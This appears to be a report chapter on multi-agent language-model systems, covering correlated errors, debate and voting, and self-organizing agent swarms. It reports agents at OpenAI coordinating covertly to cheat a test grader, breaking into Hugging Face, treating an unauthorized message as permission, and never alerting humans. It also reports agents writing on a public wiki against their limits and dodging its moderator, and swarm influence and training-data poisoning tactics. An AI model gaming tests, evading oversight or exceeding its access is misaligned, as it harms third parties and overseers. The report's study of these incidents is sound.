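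With r = 0.1, 10,000 agents are worth 10,000/1,000.9, or about 10. Adding more agents would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. If each agent is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of the 10,000 is right only about three-quarters of the time, roughly as often as a majority of 11 independent agents. (The formula strictly applies to averages, so for votes it is an approximation.)

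Correlations between models can be much higher than 0.1. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority answer was right 72 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as the best single model. Independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent.

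When all nine models agreed, as they did on 319 of the pairs, they were wrong about 9 percent of those pairs. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been roughly 0.02 percent. Some of these errors may reflect a way of reading the sentences that models share and people do not, since the models saw contradictions far too often. But the nine models were also worth only two independent ones on a separate test with fixed correct answers, in which they picked the better of two replies. People's errors overlap too, though less. Kohli estimates that ten human judges were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

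In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the two picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. Part of the difference is probably because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. However, more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. A group of better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common.

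### Sameness in open-ended work

Models also give similar answers to questions that have no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked each of 25 models for 50 metaphors about time. Most of the answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Across 100 open-ended requests, answers from different models had an average similarity of 71 to 82 percent, measured by comparing numerical representations of the texts. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

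Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, question how much this measure shows. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20 and 32 percent of pairs with different ideas exceeded 0.8, the threshold that Jiang and colleagues used for strong similarity. Pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and changing the prompt made answers more diverse.

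The original study had no human answers for comparison. Kim, Garg and colleagues report that Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared models with people on creative tasks and found the models' answers much more alike than the people's.

Such sameness can harm a group of agents even if each agent's choice is reasonable. Anthropic's experiments in August 2026 produced several examples, including the 18 of 30 agents that chose the same branch name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, multiple agents in multiple runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each member of a swarm to create something impressive, over half built either a compiler or a ray tracer, a program that draws images by following rays of light. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

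Another group of agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They wrote programs that requested access 30 times a second. This might have worked for one agent, but it overwhelmed the system when they all did it. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. Although the agents could talk beforehand, they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same moment.

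### Agreement without accuracy

Agents that start with different opinions can lose their independence by listening to one another. The DeGroot model describes this as repeated averaging. If xⱼ(t) is agent j's opinion in round t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives it, then

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ(t)

Suppose five agents estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. Agent A hears the other four, who hear only A. Each agent gives equal weight to every estimate it knows, including its own, and its weights add up to 1.

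| Round | A | B | C | D | E | Average | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 140 | 100 | 80 |
| 1 | 100 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 100 | 88 | 25 |
| 2 | 88 | 87.5 | 90 | 92.5 | 100 | 91.6 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 91.6 | 87.8 | 89 | 90.3 | 94 | 90.5 | 6.3 |
| Long run | 90.8 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 0 |

At the start, the agents disagree widely, but their average is exactly right. By the end, they all agree on a number that is about 9 too low, because A's poor first estimate has 5/13 of the influence on the result and the others have 2/13 each. Every agent except C finishes closer to the truth than it began. But averaging their first estimates would have given a better answer, and polling them afterwards doesn't help because all five now give the same number.

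If all five had heard one another, they would have agreed on 100 after one round, which is no better than the average they started with. Unequal influence improves on that average only if it favors the members who know more.

Real agents usually hold on to part of their first opinion. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds this to DeGroot's:

xᵢ(t + 1) = γ Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ(t) + (1 − γ)xᵢ(0)

An agent with γ = 0 ignores the others, and one with γ = 1 abandons its initial view entirely. Yang measured γ by changing a single neighbor's reported opinion, which was a number from 0 to 100. γ ranged from 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so raising the neighbor's number by 10 points moved DeepSeek's answer by about 4. In a check on two of the models, an unattributed number had nearly the same effect, so these agents apparently treated a peer's opinion as just another number in the prompt.

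### Voting against debate

In a typical debate between language models, several agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers, revise their own over a few rounds and then vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared this with taking a majority vote on the first answers of five agents. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) ran a stricter comparison on 23 small models, in which both methods produced nine answers per question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Its first two rows come from *Debate or Vote*, which tested several forms of debate; they show the best form for each model.

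| Models and tests | One agent | Debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, seven tests | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, seven tests | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |
| 23 small models, four tests | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |

Choi and colleagues explain this mathematically. An agent's belief is like an urn of 10 balls, six marked with the right answer and four with a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball, then adds a matching ball for each answer it hears from five peers with identical urns. On average, three of those answers are right, so the urn now holds nine right balls out of 15, still 60 percent. Any one debate may move toward the right answer or away from it, but the expected share of right balls stays the same. The proof assumes that agents only count answers and cannot tell a good argument from a bad one.

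Actual agents do somewhat better than that. Ferreira and colleagues found that debate corrected 7.6 percent of answers and made 4.0 percent wrong that had been right. In teams made up of different models, accuracy rose from 84.6 to 87.2 percent after the first exchange and stayed level afterwards. But in these tests, a vote among more independent answers achieved as much, while debate used 3.4 times as many tokens because agents had to reread the growing transcript.

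The outcome also depends on the model. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports little gain over voting with Qwen2.5-3B but a lasting gain with the newer Qwen3-4B. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents both the urn argument and a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat voting under other assumptions. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because frontier models already answer nearly all of these test questions correctly, so the experiments do not show whether debate would help stronger models on harder problems.

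### Facts that only some members have

In all those tests, every agent saw the whole question. When the facts are split among agents, a vote on first answers can fail almost completely. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 tasks in which the facts are split this way. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All of them know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes it look like a bad choice. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge to West City, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and a fire has stopped that truck. The agents have to combine these facts to see that they should take the driveway to North Hill.

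Before discussion, agents chose correctly in 8 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the model. After discussion, the average across 15 models was 30 percent, compared with 81 percent for a single agent that had all the facts. In a similar test by Anthropic, groups of agents running a newer model, Mythos 5, succeeded about 85 percent of the time.

The main difficulty was getting agents to share the facts they held. When Li and colleagues made every agent state everything it knew at the start, GPT-4.1's success rate on 18 tasks rose from 4 to 93 percent. Merely telling agents to share all their information worked less well, reaching 47 percent on three tasks. Longer discussions did not solve the problem either. Accuracy peaked at 15 rounds and was lower at 20. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, though the team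 had only five tasks for the larger groups.

Human groups have the same weakness. On three of these tasks, people were right 39 percent of the time after discussion and 60 percent when they had every fact from the start. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), which found that groups spend much more time on facts every member knows than on facts only one member knows.

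### A source that lies

Sharing more information helps only if the information is true. In another test by Anthropic, a listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the listener had no warning that a source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Mythos 5 stayed at about 85 percent correct on the routing task as the lying rate increased, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent.

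A liar and a member with a decisive private fact can look the same to the rest of the group, since both contradict what everyone else believes. Making agents more skeptical in general helps them resist the liar but also leads them to dismiss the member who is right. Anthropic notes that human institutions handle this case by case. Courts, for instance, give less weight to witnesses with something to gain but protect a lone witness. Agents usually have no reputation to lose and no colleagues who remember them, so a group must judge a claim mostly by its content and whether other evidence supports it.

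### What improves a group's judgment

Using different models is the obvious remedy for shared mistakes, but it helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the joint rate is

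F = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose that two models each accept 30 percent of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models from one family, both models accept 16.6 percent of false claims. If it is 0.26, their average for models from different families, both accept 14.5 percent. Lowering each model's error rate to 25 percent while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce the figure more, to 13.0 percent. In their data, switching to models from different families changed the rate at which both accepted a false claim by less than one percentage point, and whether it rose or fell depended on how they extracted the models' verdicts.

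Models from different developers do not necessarily make different errors either. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from two developers. Mixed teams can still be useful. In experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, voting among several small models often beat the best of them. But a team's accuracy depended on how strong its members were, not on how many model families they came from. Giving different personalities to copies of one of these small models lowered accuracy. It therefore makes sense to choose accurate models first, then test whether they fail on the same questions.

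Agents that first answer privately record their own views before they can copy one another's mistakes. When different agents hold different facts, they also need to share them before the final vote. Li and colleagues tried a short procedure in which each agent spent two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarized the evidence and voted. Success rates rose from 4 to 80 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 73 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the agents were not told that they had different information.

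Dissent is worth preserving because the minority is sometimes right. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), the majority vote of three agents based on different models was right 74.3 percent of the time. A system that recognized every correct minority would have reached 84.3 percent. Ordering an agent to disagree is a less reliable way to get this benefit. On tasks where some facts were not known to every agent, including one such dissenter in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23 to 49 percent but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89 to 31 percent. These results favor recording disagreements that arise naturally and examining the reasons for them.

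Using many agents helps most when their results can be checked, because the group then needs only one correct member. If 20 independent agents each have a 10 percent chance of solving a problem, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent, while a majority vote would almost never be right. Software tests and computer-checked proofs provide such checks in programming and mathematics. Choi and colleagues simulated a perfect check by letting agents in a debate keep any correct answer they reached. Accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B rose to between 82 and 84 percent, compared with 77 percent for voting.

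Where no full check exists, a partial one may catch some shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, even if the examiner doesn't know which. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, the method exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written answers. It cannot expose the rest, because both models also rejected the true claim, so their answers were consistent.

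## What agents have done when they organized themselves

In most experiments, people give a group of agents a common goal, a place to write or both. In 2026, some agents organized themselves in ways that nobody had planned. Researchers have studied two such cases in detail, one inside OpenAI in July and one on a nearly abandoned German wiki a few weeks earlier. A third case, Moltbook, is a social platform that people built for agents.

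### The message board at OpenAI

On July 7, OpenAI began a new round of ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, with tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep apart. Each agent had to retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag, from a program by exploiting one particular flaw. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw gave no access to the flag. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task noticed other agents running alongside it and posted a request for ideas where they could all read it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. While trying to cheat the test, they broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets.

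These figures come from Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI examining the messages and the transcripts of about 1,300 agents. They sorted most of the agents' posts by purpose.

| Kind of post | Number, July 7–13 |
|---|---|
| Information or ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions or requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

Only about one post in 20 was mainly about coordinating work. Far more often, agents posted their findings and let others decide how to use them, as agents in experiments do with a shared record. A typical request for help named the sender and the intended reader, described the problem in a few words and ended with a label for the reply. Some agents offered to review another's code, and agents with identical tasks formed teams.

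The agents pooled their findings and could soon work out the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded from it that the grader would reject a correct flag if an agent had obtained it in the wrong way, so hundreds of them spent days trying to get around this check. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have passed with the flags they already had. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the same research model, so the group had little of the variety that might have led a member to question whether the check existed.

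The agents also developed conventions for using the board. On July 9, one created a mailbox, a separate place where others could leave messages for it, but nobody ever did. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list had grown too long. Another mailbox appeared about eight hours after that, and within minutes a different agent inspected it and copied the pattern. By July 13, agents had used mailboxes for more than 19,000 messages. Like a word in the naming game, a mailbox is useful only if other agents know about it and use it.

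### A coordinator emerges

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent introduced itself. It had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger remaining computing budget. The founder decided the newcomer could take over its research, and posted a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer used the file to skip a check the founder had already made.

This successor then became the board's main coordinator. It noted "too many duplicate efforts" in its reasoning and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. Many of those agents divided their work and passed parts on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the successor.

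Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor sent about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active. They put its share closer to 20 percent on July 9 and at about 5 percent by July 11, when other agents were coordinating the attack on Hugging Face. These estimates are uncertain because they combine two ways of counting assignments.

The swarm was therefore only partly decentralized. It had produced several coordinators, but none had full control. The successor assigned some of the work, saw only what other agents chose to post, and relied on them to accept its assignments.

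Most agents also joined the attack without an order. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 hoped to learn about the grader, while only 25 referred to an assignment or a division of labor, and 21 to helping their peers.

Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all the central coordinators of the attack that the investigators had identified. Activity then fell sharply. The drop does not show how much the swarm depended on its coordinators, because so many ordinary agents stopped at the same time.

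### Holds, vetoes and owners

With hundreds of agents using the same files and machines, one agent could easily undo another's work. To prevent this, the agents came to use four terms. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, VETO to block a proposal, and STOP to call for an activity to end. They used "owner" for the agent responsible for a shared resource or line of work.

In one team of agents, only the owner of a shared file was supposed to write to it. The file disappeared and the owner did not respond. A teammate with a copy weighed whether breaking the rule was worse than leaving the file missing, and looked at how the team had handled an earlier case. It then announced a countdown before restoring the file, and put its copy in place when nobody vetoed the plan. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate and did not change the file.

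But nothing enforced these rules. One agent invited vetoes on a risky step, allowed only about 40 seconds, and went ahead when none arrived. Another found that somebody had changed its files despite a HOLD. Software enforces claims in Mao and colleagues' task queue, but at OpenAI a claim was only a message, which worked when other agents read it and chose to respect it.

The terms could restrain agents as well as organize them. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data, but first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people into giving access), and the first dropped the idea. Such restraint was rare. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but continued it. Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

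Because anyone could post under any name, the agents also had trouble knowing whom to believe. On July 13, one agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action. Some agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, so that readers could check that two messages came from the same sender. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys. But signatures only helped if readers checked them, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without doing so.

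### Risking a task for the group

An agent stopped running when it submitted its answer, so it could never see how the grader treated that answer. A group could get around this if one agent arranged for information about the grading to reach the others after it had stopped. An agent that ran such an experiment risked failing its own task, and only the others could use the results.

The successor appointed recruiters to find volunteers, mainly among agents with little budget left. Some recruiters applied pressure. One volunteer agreed to an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. A recruiter replied that the volunteer had already spoiled its own chances, but the result could save hundreds of others. The volunteer appears to have gone ahead. In another experiment, an agent tried a method that risked a permanent crash. It never reported back, and other agents then warned everyone not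 to repeat the method.

These agents gave up less than it may seem, because many believed the grader would disqualify them anyway. One reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed one of these experiments withdrew when its own turn came, because it judged the risk to its score too high.

By coordinating, the agents learned some things about the grader that no single agent could have learned, but by July 13 they had not found a general way to fool it. Wijk and colleagues say it is difficult to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

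The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous transcripts. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the swarm look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. The problem affects message counts less than stories about particular agents.

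### The German wiki

The second group used DSEWiki, a German wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the previous ten years. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reports about 18,000 posts by agents, most of them on this site. According to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), agents posted there under 3,700 names they had given themselves. The number of agents could be higher or lower, since an agent could use several names or share one with others.

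The agents answered questions by looking things up on the web. They could read websites but were not supposed to write to them. A task usually had five questions. In one example, agents had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of more than 40 minutes, and only 65 seconds for a later question. An agent that knew the later questions in advance could prepare during the break, so agents that had already seen a question posted it with their answer, and others used that answer when they received the same question.

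The first posts, on May 24, were lists of useful links. Agents began to address one another on June 16. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, counts about 13,000 edits over the following week. When a moderator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, an agent noticed the pattern and made a backup whose name began with "ZZZ". The edits stopped abruptly on June 22, apart from a few in early July. Visitors from addresses linked to OpenAI had first appeared the day before, so Von Arx and colleagues think OpenAI probably intervened.

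Von Arx and colleagues had only the agents' posts, not their private reasoning or instructions, and could not tell whether the tasks were part of training or testing. Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) reports that they attributed the agents to OpenAI because many of the agents' names referred to the company and 98.5 percent of the agents' edits on DSEWiki came from Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI has since acknowledged the activity on the German wiki, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

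Volunteers have since found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a high school chemistry class's wiki. Axios reports that most of these finds consist of only a few posts, that much of the activity is unconfirmed, and that most of the new sites have no known link to any company.

It is also unclear how so many agents found the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests they may have learned of it during training. If agents that used the wiki scored well, training could have made later versions of the model more likely to use it. In that case, part of the coordination would have happened before the agents started work, through their shared model.

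### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents only, opened on January 28, 2026. Within three days, more than 150,000 agents had registered and set up over 2,200 communities, on subjects from philosophy to cryptocurrency. By January 31, they were posting nearly 43,000 times a day.

Most agents did not stay active for long. The blogger ostegm analyzed the platform's posts and found that only 19 percent of agents had posted five or more times, and fewer than 1 percent had posted 50 or more. One spam bot made 5,839 nearly identical posts. Removing spam reduced the more active agents' posts by a fifth, from 56,700 to 45,225. The number of registered agents is therefore a poor measure of the size of any functioning community.

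It is hard to tell how much the agents influenced one another. Agents built on similar models may write about the same subjects, such as whether they are conscious, without reading one another's posts. Replies also drifted quickly from the content of the opening post, even in threads that agents seem to have started on their own, so any influence within a thread was short-lived.

People also shaped what the agents wrote. Each agent had an owner who set it up and could tell it what to post, and readers cannot tell from a post whether the idea came from the owner or the agent. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence of what agents do when left alone. It had over 100 times as many members as OpenAI's message board, but its members had no common problem that would have made one agent's findings useful to the rest.

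### A society of machines?

Some commentators saw the events at OpenAI as the start of a machine society. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* (2026), quotes a Dwarkesh Podcast summary that describes "three consecutive secret AI civilizations", each arising from the remains of the last. Import AI makes the more limited prediction that more capable agents will increasingly create their own ways to communicate and form temporary collectives, and warns that this could make it easier for them to develop harmful goals.

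Agents at OpenAI had used earlier boards since May, but the company erased the messages on July 6, before the July board began. According to OpenAI, the research model behind most of the activity had been in training while an earlier board existed. The model may therefore have kept the habit of looking for such a channel. Something closer to a tradition appeared after July 13, when later agents found the July board and adopted its system of signatures.

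Newport, a computer scientist, first argued that an "agent swarm" is just a way to keep prompts from getting too long, by having a program hand parts of its task to other programs. He corrected this on September 1, after reading the report by Wijk and colleagues more closely. OpenAI had launched hundreds of separate agents, and they had found one another.

His stronger objection is that the reasoning a model writes down may not be what led to its action, and may echo science fiction from the training data. This is a good reason to doubt that agents felt excitement or wanted to help their peers, but it matters less for what they did. The successor read the founder's file and changed its plans, whatever led the founder to hand it over.

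The essayist Venkatesh Rao, in a piece written with AI assistance, argues that both sides tell a familiar story that goes beyond the evidence. Observers can see an agent use its remaining computing on an experiment that benefits others, but calling this a sacrifice for its comrades attributes loyalty and an awareness of death to the agent, and there is no evidence for either.

Rao also separates three kinds of autonomy. Nobody has shown that the agents invented an ultimate goal of their own, and nearly everything they did was aimed at passing the test. They clearly made their own plans, and they organized themselves at least to some extent. Rao describes a case from OpenAI's account in which an agent recognized that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorized. When another agent, which had no authority to give permission, posted GO with a deadline, the first treated the message as permission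 and went ahead.

Critics such as the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf, whom Rao cites, put more weight on OpenAI's poor security. Better security could have kept the agents apart and off the internet. Rao points out that poor security explains how the agents could communicate, but not why they used the opportunity to divide up work and set rules.

### How unusual were the conditions?

Broken tasks contributed greatly to what happened in July. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22 percent, had never been solved by any model. Yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

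The research model was also unusually persistent. OpenAI had trained it to keep working for a long time, and gave some agents far more computing power than its customers can use. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the board. For the test, OpenAI had also turned off safeguards used in its products. In a later experiment, agents were over 100 times less likely to break into other systems during ExploitGym when they were given the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally runs with.

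Training may also have taught the agents to collaborate, a possibility that Wijk and colleagues mention but did not investigate. OpenAI found more direct evidence when it reviewed past training. It had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and some then learned to improvise other channels when that tool was unavailable. An agent might leave a note in a shared system as a reminder to itself, and another would find the note and infer that other agents were using the system. Training sometimes rewarded the collaboration that followed. Over one training run, unauthorized messages did not become much more common, but serious cases, such as passing on data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply.

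The agents on the wiki organized under less extreme conditions. They had questions they could answer and permission to read the web, which the agents in the July test lacked. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers consider the wiki agents a separate swarm. Tight time limits and repeated questions seem to have been enough to make sharing worthwhile. But both groups came from OpenAI and similar training could have influenced them, so the two cases are not independent evidence of how agents from other companies would behave.

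Rao proposes testing this directly by fixing the security failures, giving a large population of agents a safe place to write and hard, separate tasks, and seeing whether they organize again. Earlier experiments have tested part of this. Anthropic's 45 agents organized themselves, but Anthropic had given them a forum and a common goal. The agents that Abrahamsson and colleagues tested used one another's notes without being told about other agents, but there were only four and their problems were short. Neither experiment gave agents an impossible task and several days to keep trying.

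## How a swarm can fake public agreement

The agents at OpenAI and on the German wiki wrote mainly for one another. Agents can also pose as people and write for a human audience. Whoever controls them can use them this way in an influence operation, an organized, covert effort to change what a public believes or does. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue that swarms could make such operations far more effective by faking public agreement. The researchers expect the harm to depend on how platforms, politicians and the media respond.

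### From personas to a false majority

A persona is a lasting false identity, with a history and a style, that an agent uses to take part in public debate. One operator could run thousands of them, each with a memory of what it has said and whom it has met. A persona might discuss gardening for months before it mentions an election, and by then the people in those discussions would know it.

The agents also have to get into communities where people will listen to them. They can map who follows whom, identify what a group believes and write in its slang. Once inside, an agent can see which of its messages draw likes and replies, and the swarm can copy the successful ones. Schroeder and colleagues think a swarm with enough feedback could run millions of these small tests, far faster than human campaigners could.

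Finally, personas in different communities begin to make compatible arguments. One might complain in a group for shopkeepers that a new health rule costs too much, while another might tell a group of veterans that it restricts their freedom. Someone who reads both posts sees what look like two strangers with different backgrounds opposing the same rule. The result is fabricated consensus, the false impression that many independent people agree.

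Older bots repeated one script on a schedule to push a message up a platform's rankings through volume. A 2025 preprint by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues compares them to megaphones. Platforms catch such bots by looking for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, such as 500 accounts that post the same sentence within a minute. But when 500 personas make different arguments at different times over a month, each account looks ordinary, and an investigator has to find what connects them.

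In the best-known campaign of the older kind, Russia's Internet Research Agency tried to influence the 2016 US election through Twitter, but 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no change in opinions or turnout. The preprint attributes this to human labor, blunt messages and slow adjustment, all of which AI could overcome. The published article does not attribute it entirely to technical shortcomings. If the campaign failed because few people were interested, better technology may not make similar campaigns much more effective.

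### How a minority can look like a majority

Hardly anyone knows what the whole public thinks, so people judge by the opinions they see, and a large share of those come from popular accounts. Imagine a network with three popular accounts, which support a new tax, and nine ordinary users, who oppose it. Each ordinary user follows two of the popular accounts and one other ordinary user. Only 25 percent of the network supports the tax, but each ordinary user sees two supporters and one opponent. Researchers call this the majority illusion. If the only three supporters were ordinary users instead, no ordinary user would see a majority in favor.

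The illusion can become real if people adjust what they say to match what they see. The popular accounts are X, Y and Z, and each user follows the next, with user 9 following user 1. Users 1 to 3 also follow X and Y, users 4 to 6 follow Y and Z, and users 7 to 9 follow X and Z. This time only X and Y support the tax. In each round, a user publicly supports it if at least two of the three accounts they follow publicly supported it in the previous round.

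| Round | New supporters | Supporters out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | X and Y | 2 |
| 1 | Users 1, 2 and 3 | 5 |
| 2 | User 9 | 6 |
| 3 | User 8 | 7 |
| 4 | User 7 | 8 |
| 5 | User 6 | 9 |
| 6 | User 5 | 10 |
| 7 | User 4 | 11 |

At first, only three users see a majority in favor. They are enough to convince user 9, who convinces user 8, and so on around the circle. Real people are less easily led, and one stubborn person can stop the spread. If user 9 keeps opposing the tax, user 8 never sees more than one supporter, and the total stays at five.

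A swarm may not need popular accounts to fake public agreement. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that agents could work at the edges of a network, where political mobilization often begins, and add likes to posts to make them seem widely supported. A few dozen personas could also fill the replies under someone else's popular post.

The deception is more effective because people have good reason to consider how many others agree. Suppose a yes-or-no question starts with even odds and each person is right 60 percent of the time. One person's answer then has odds of 1.5 to 1 of being right. If ten people independently give the same answer, the odds rise to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, which is a probability of 98 percent. If one operator wrote all ten posts, they provide no more evidence than one opinion, and the probability is at most 60 percent. In the terms used earlier for correlated errors,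 the correlation is 1 and the effective number of members is 1, however many personas the operator adds.

### Harassment and text written for machines

Schroeder and colleagues also warn that a swarm could harass a politician, journalist or dissident through thousands of personas that adjust their abuse to the target's replies. The abuse would look like spontaneous anger, and the target might leave public life before anyone could show that it was organized. In the example above, an operator would harass user 9.

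Organized harassment exists, but the evidence so far suggests that people run it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT edit status reports on covert operations. OpenAI concluded that the reports showed a large, sustained effort to suppress dissent. ChatGPT refused to help the same user plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister.

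Operators can also target future AI models instead of human readers by filling the web with text that they hope developers will use for training. This tactic is known as LLM grooming. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network seems to use it. The network duplicates articles across hundreds of web domains that are awkward to use and have few visitors, so the articles are probably meant mainly for software that collects training text.

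Planted text can influence a model if enough of it gets into the training data. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) cite work by Waight and colleagues, who found Chinese state-coordinated media in training data. Further training on such material made open-weight models more favorable to China's leaders and institutions. A swarm could produce text for the same purpose, though the Chinese case did not involve one.

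Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to tell different groups different stories, so that the groups find it harder to agree. Swarms could discourage selected voters from voting, or spread doubts about courts and electoral commissions until postponing an election seems acceptable. Exposing a swarm might still help its operator, since people who learn that many accounts are fake may stop trusting real ones.

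### Whether agents can change minds

Conversations with a chatbot can change political opinions. Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss experiments in which such conversations shifted voters' preferences between candidates and durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Models became up to 51 percent more persuasive when trained to persuade, and up to 27 percent more persuasive with better prompts. The same methods made the models' claims less accurate.

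Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered much less in that study. This weakens one concern about swarms, that they could adapt their arguments to each audience. A swarm may still need to adopt a community's slang and habits, but to be accepted there rather than to make its arguments more persuasive. The participants had also agreed to a conversation, whereas someone scrolling through a feed can ignore a persona.

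AI can also increase the volume of propaganda without making it less credible. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a website with ties to Russia that had begun to use AI. The site's output rose, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

A fabricated consensus may persuade people partly through the number of agents that seem to agree. Song, Tan and colleagues tested this in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) by having people discuss social issues with either one agent or several, while keeping the content of the conversation the same. People who faced several agents felt more pressure and moved further toward the agents' opinion. The number of agents therefore had an effect of its own, but the experiment was too short to show whether the change would last after people talked with friends who disagreed.

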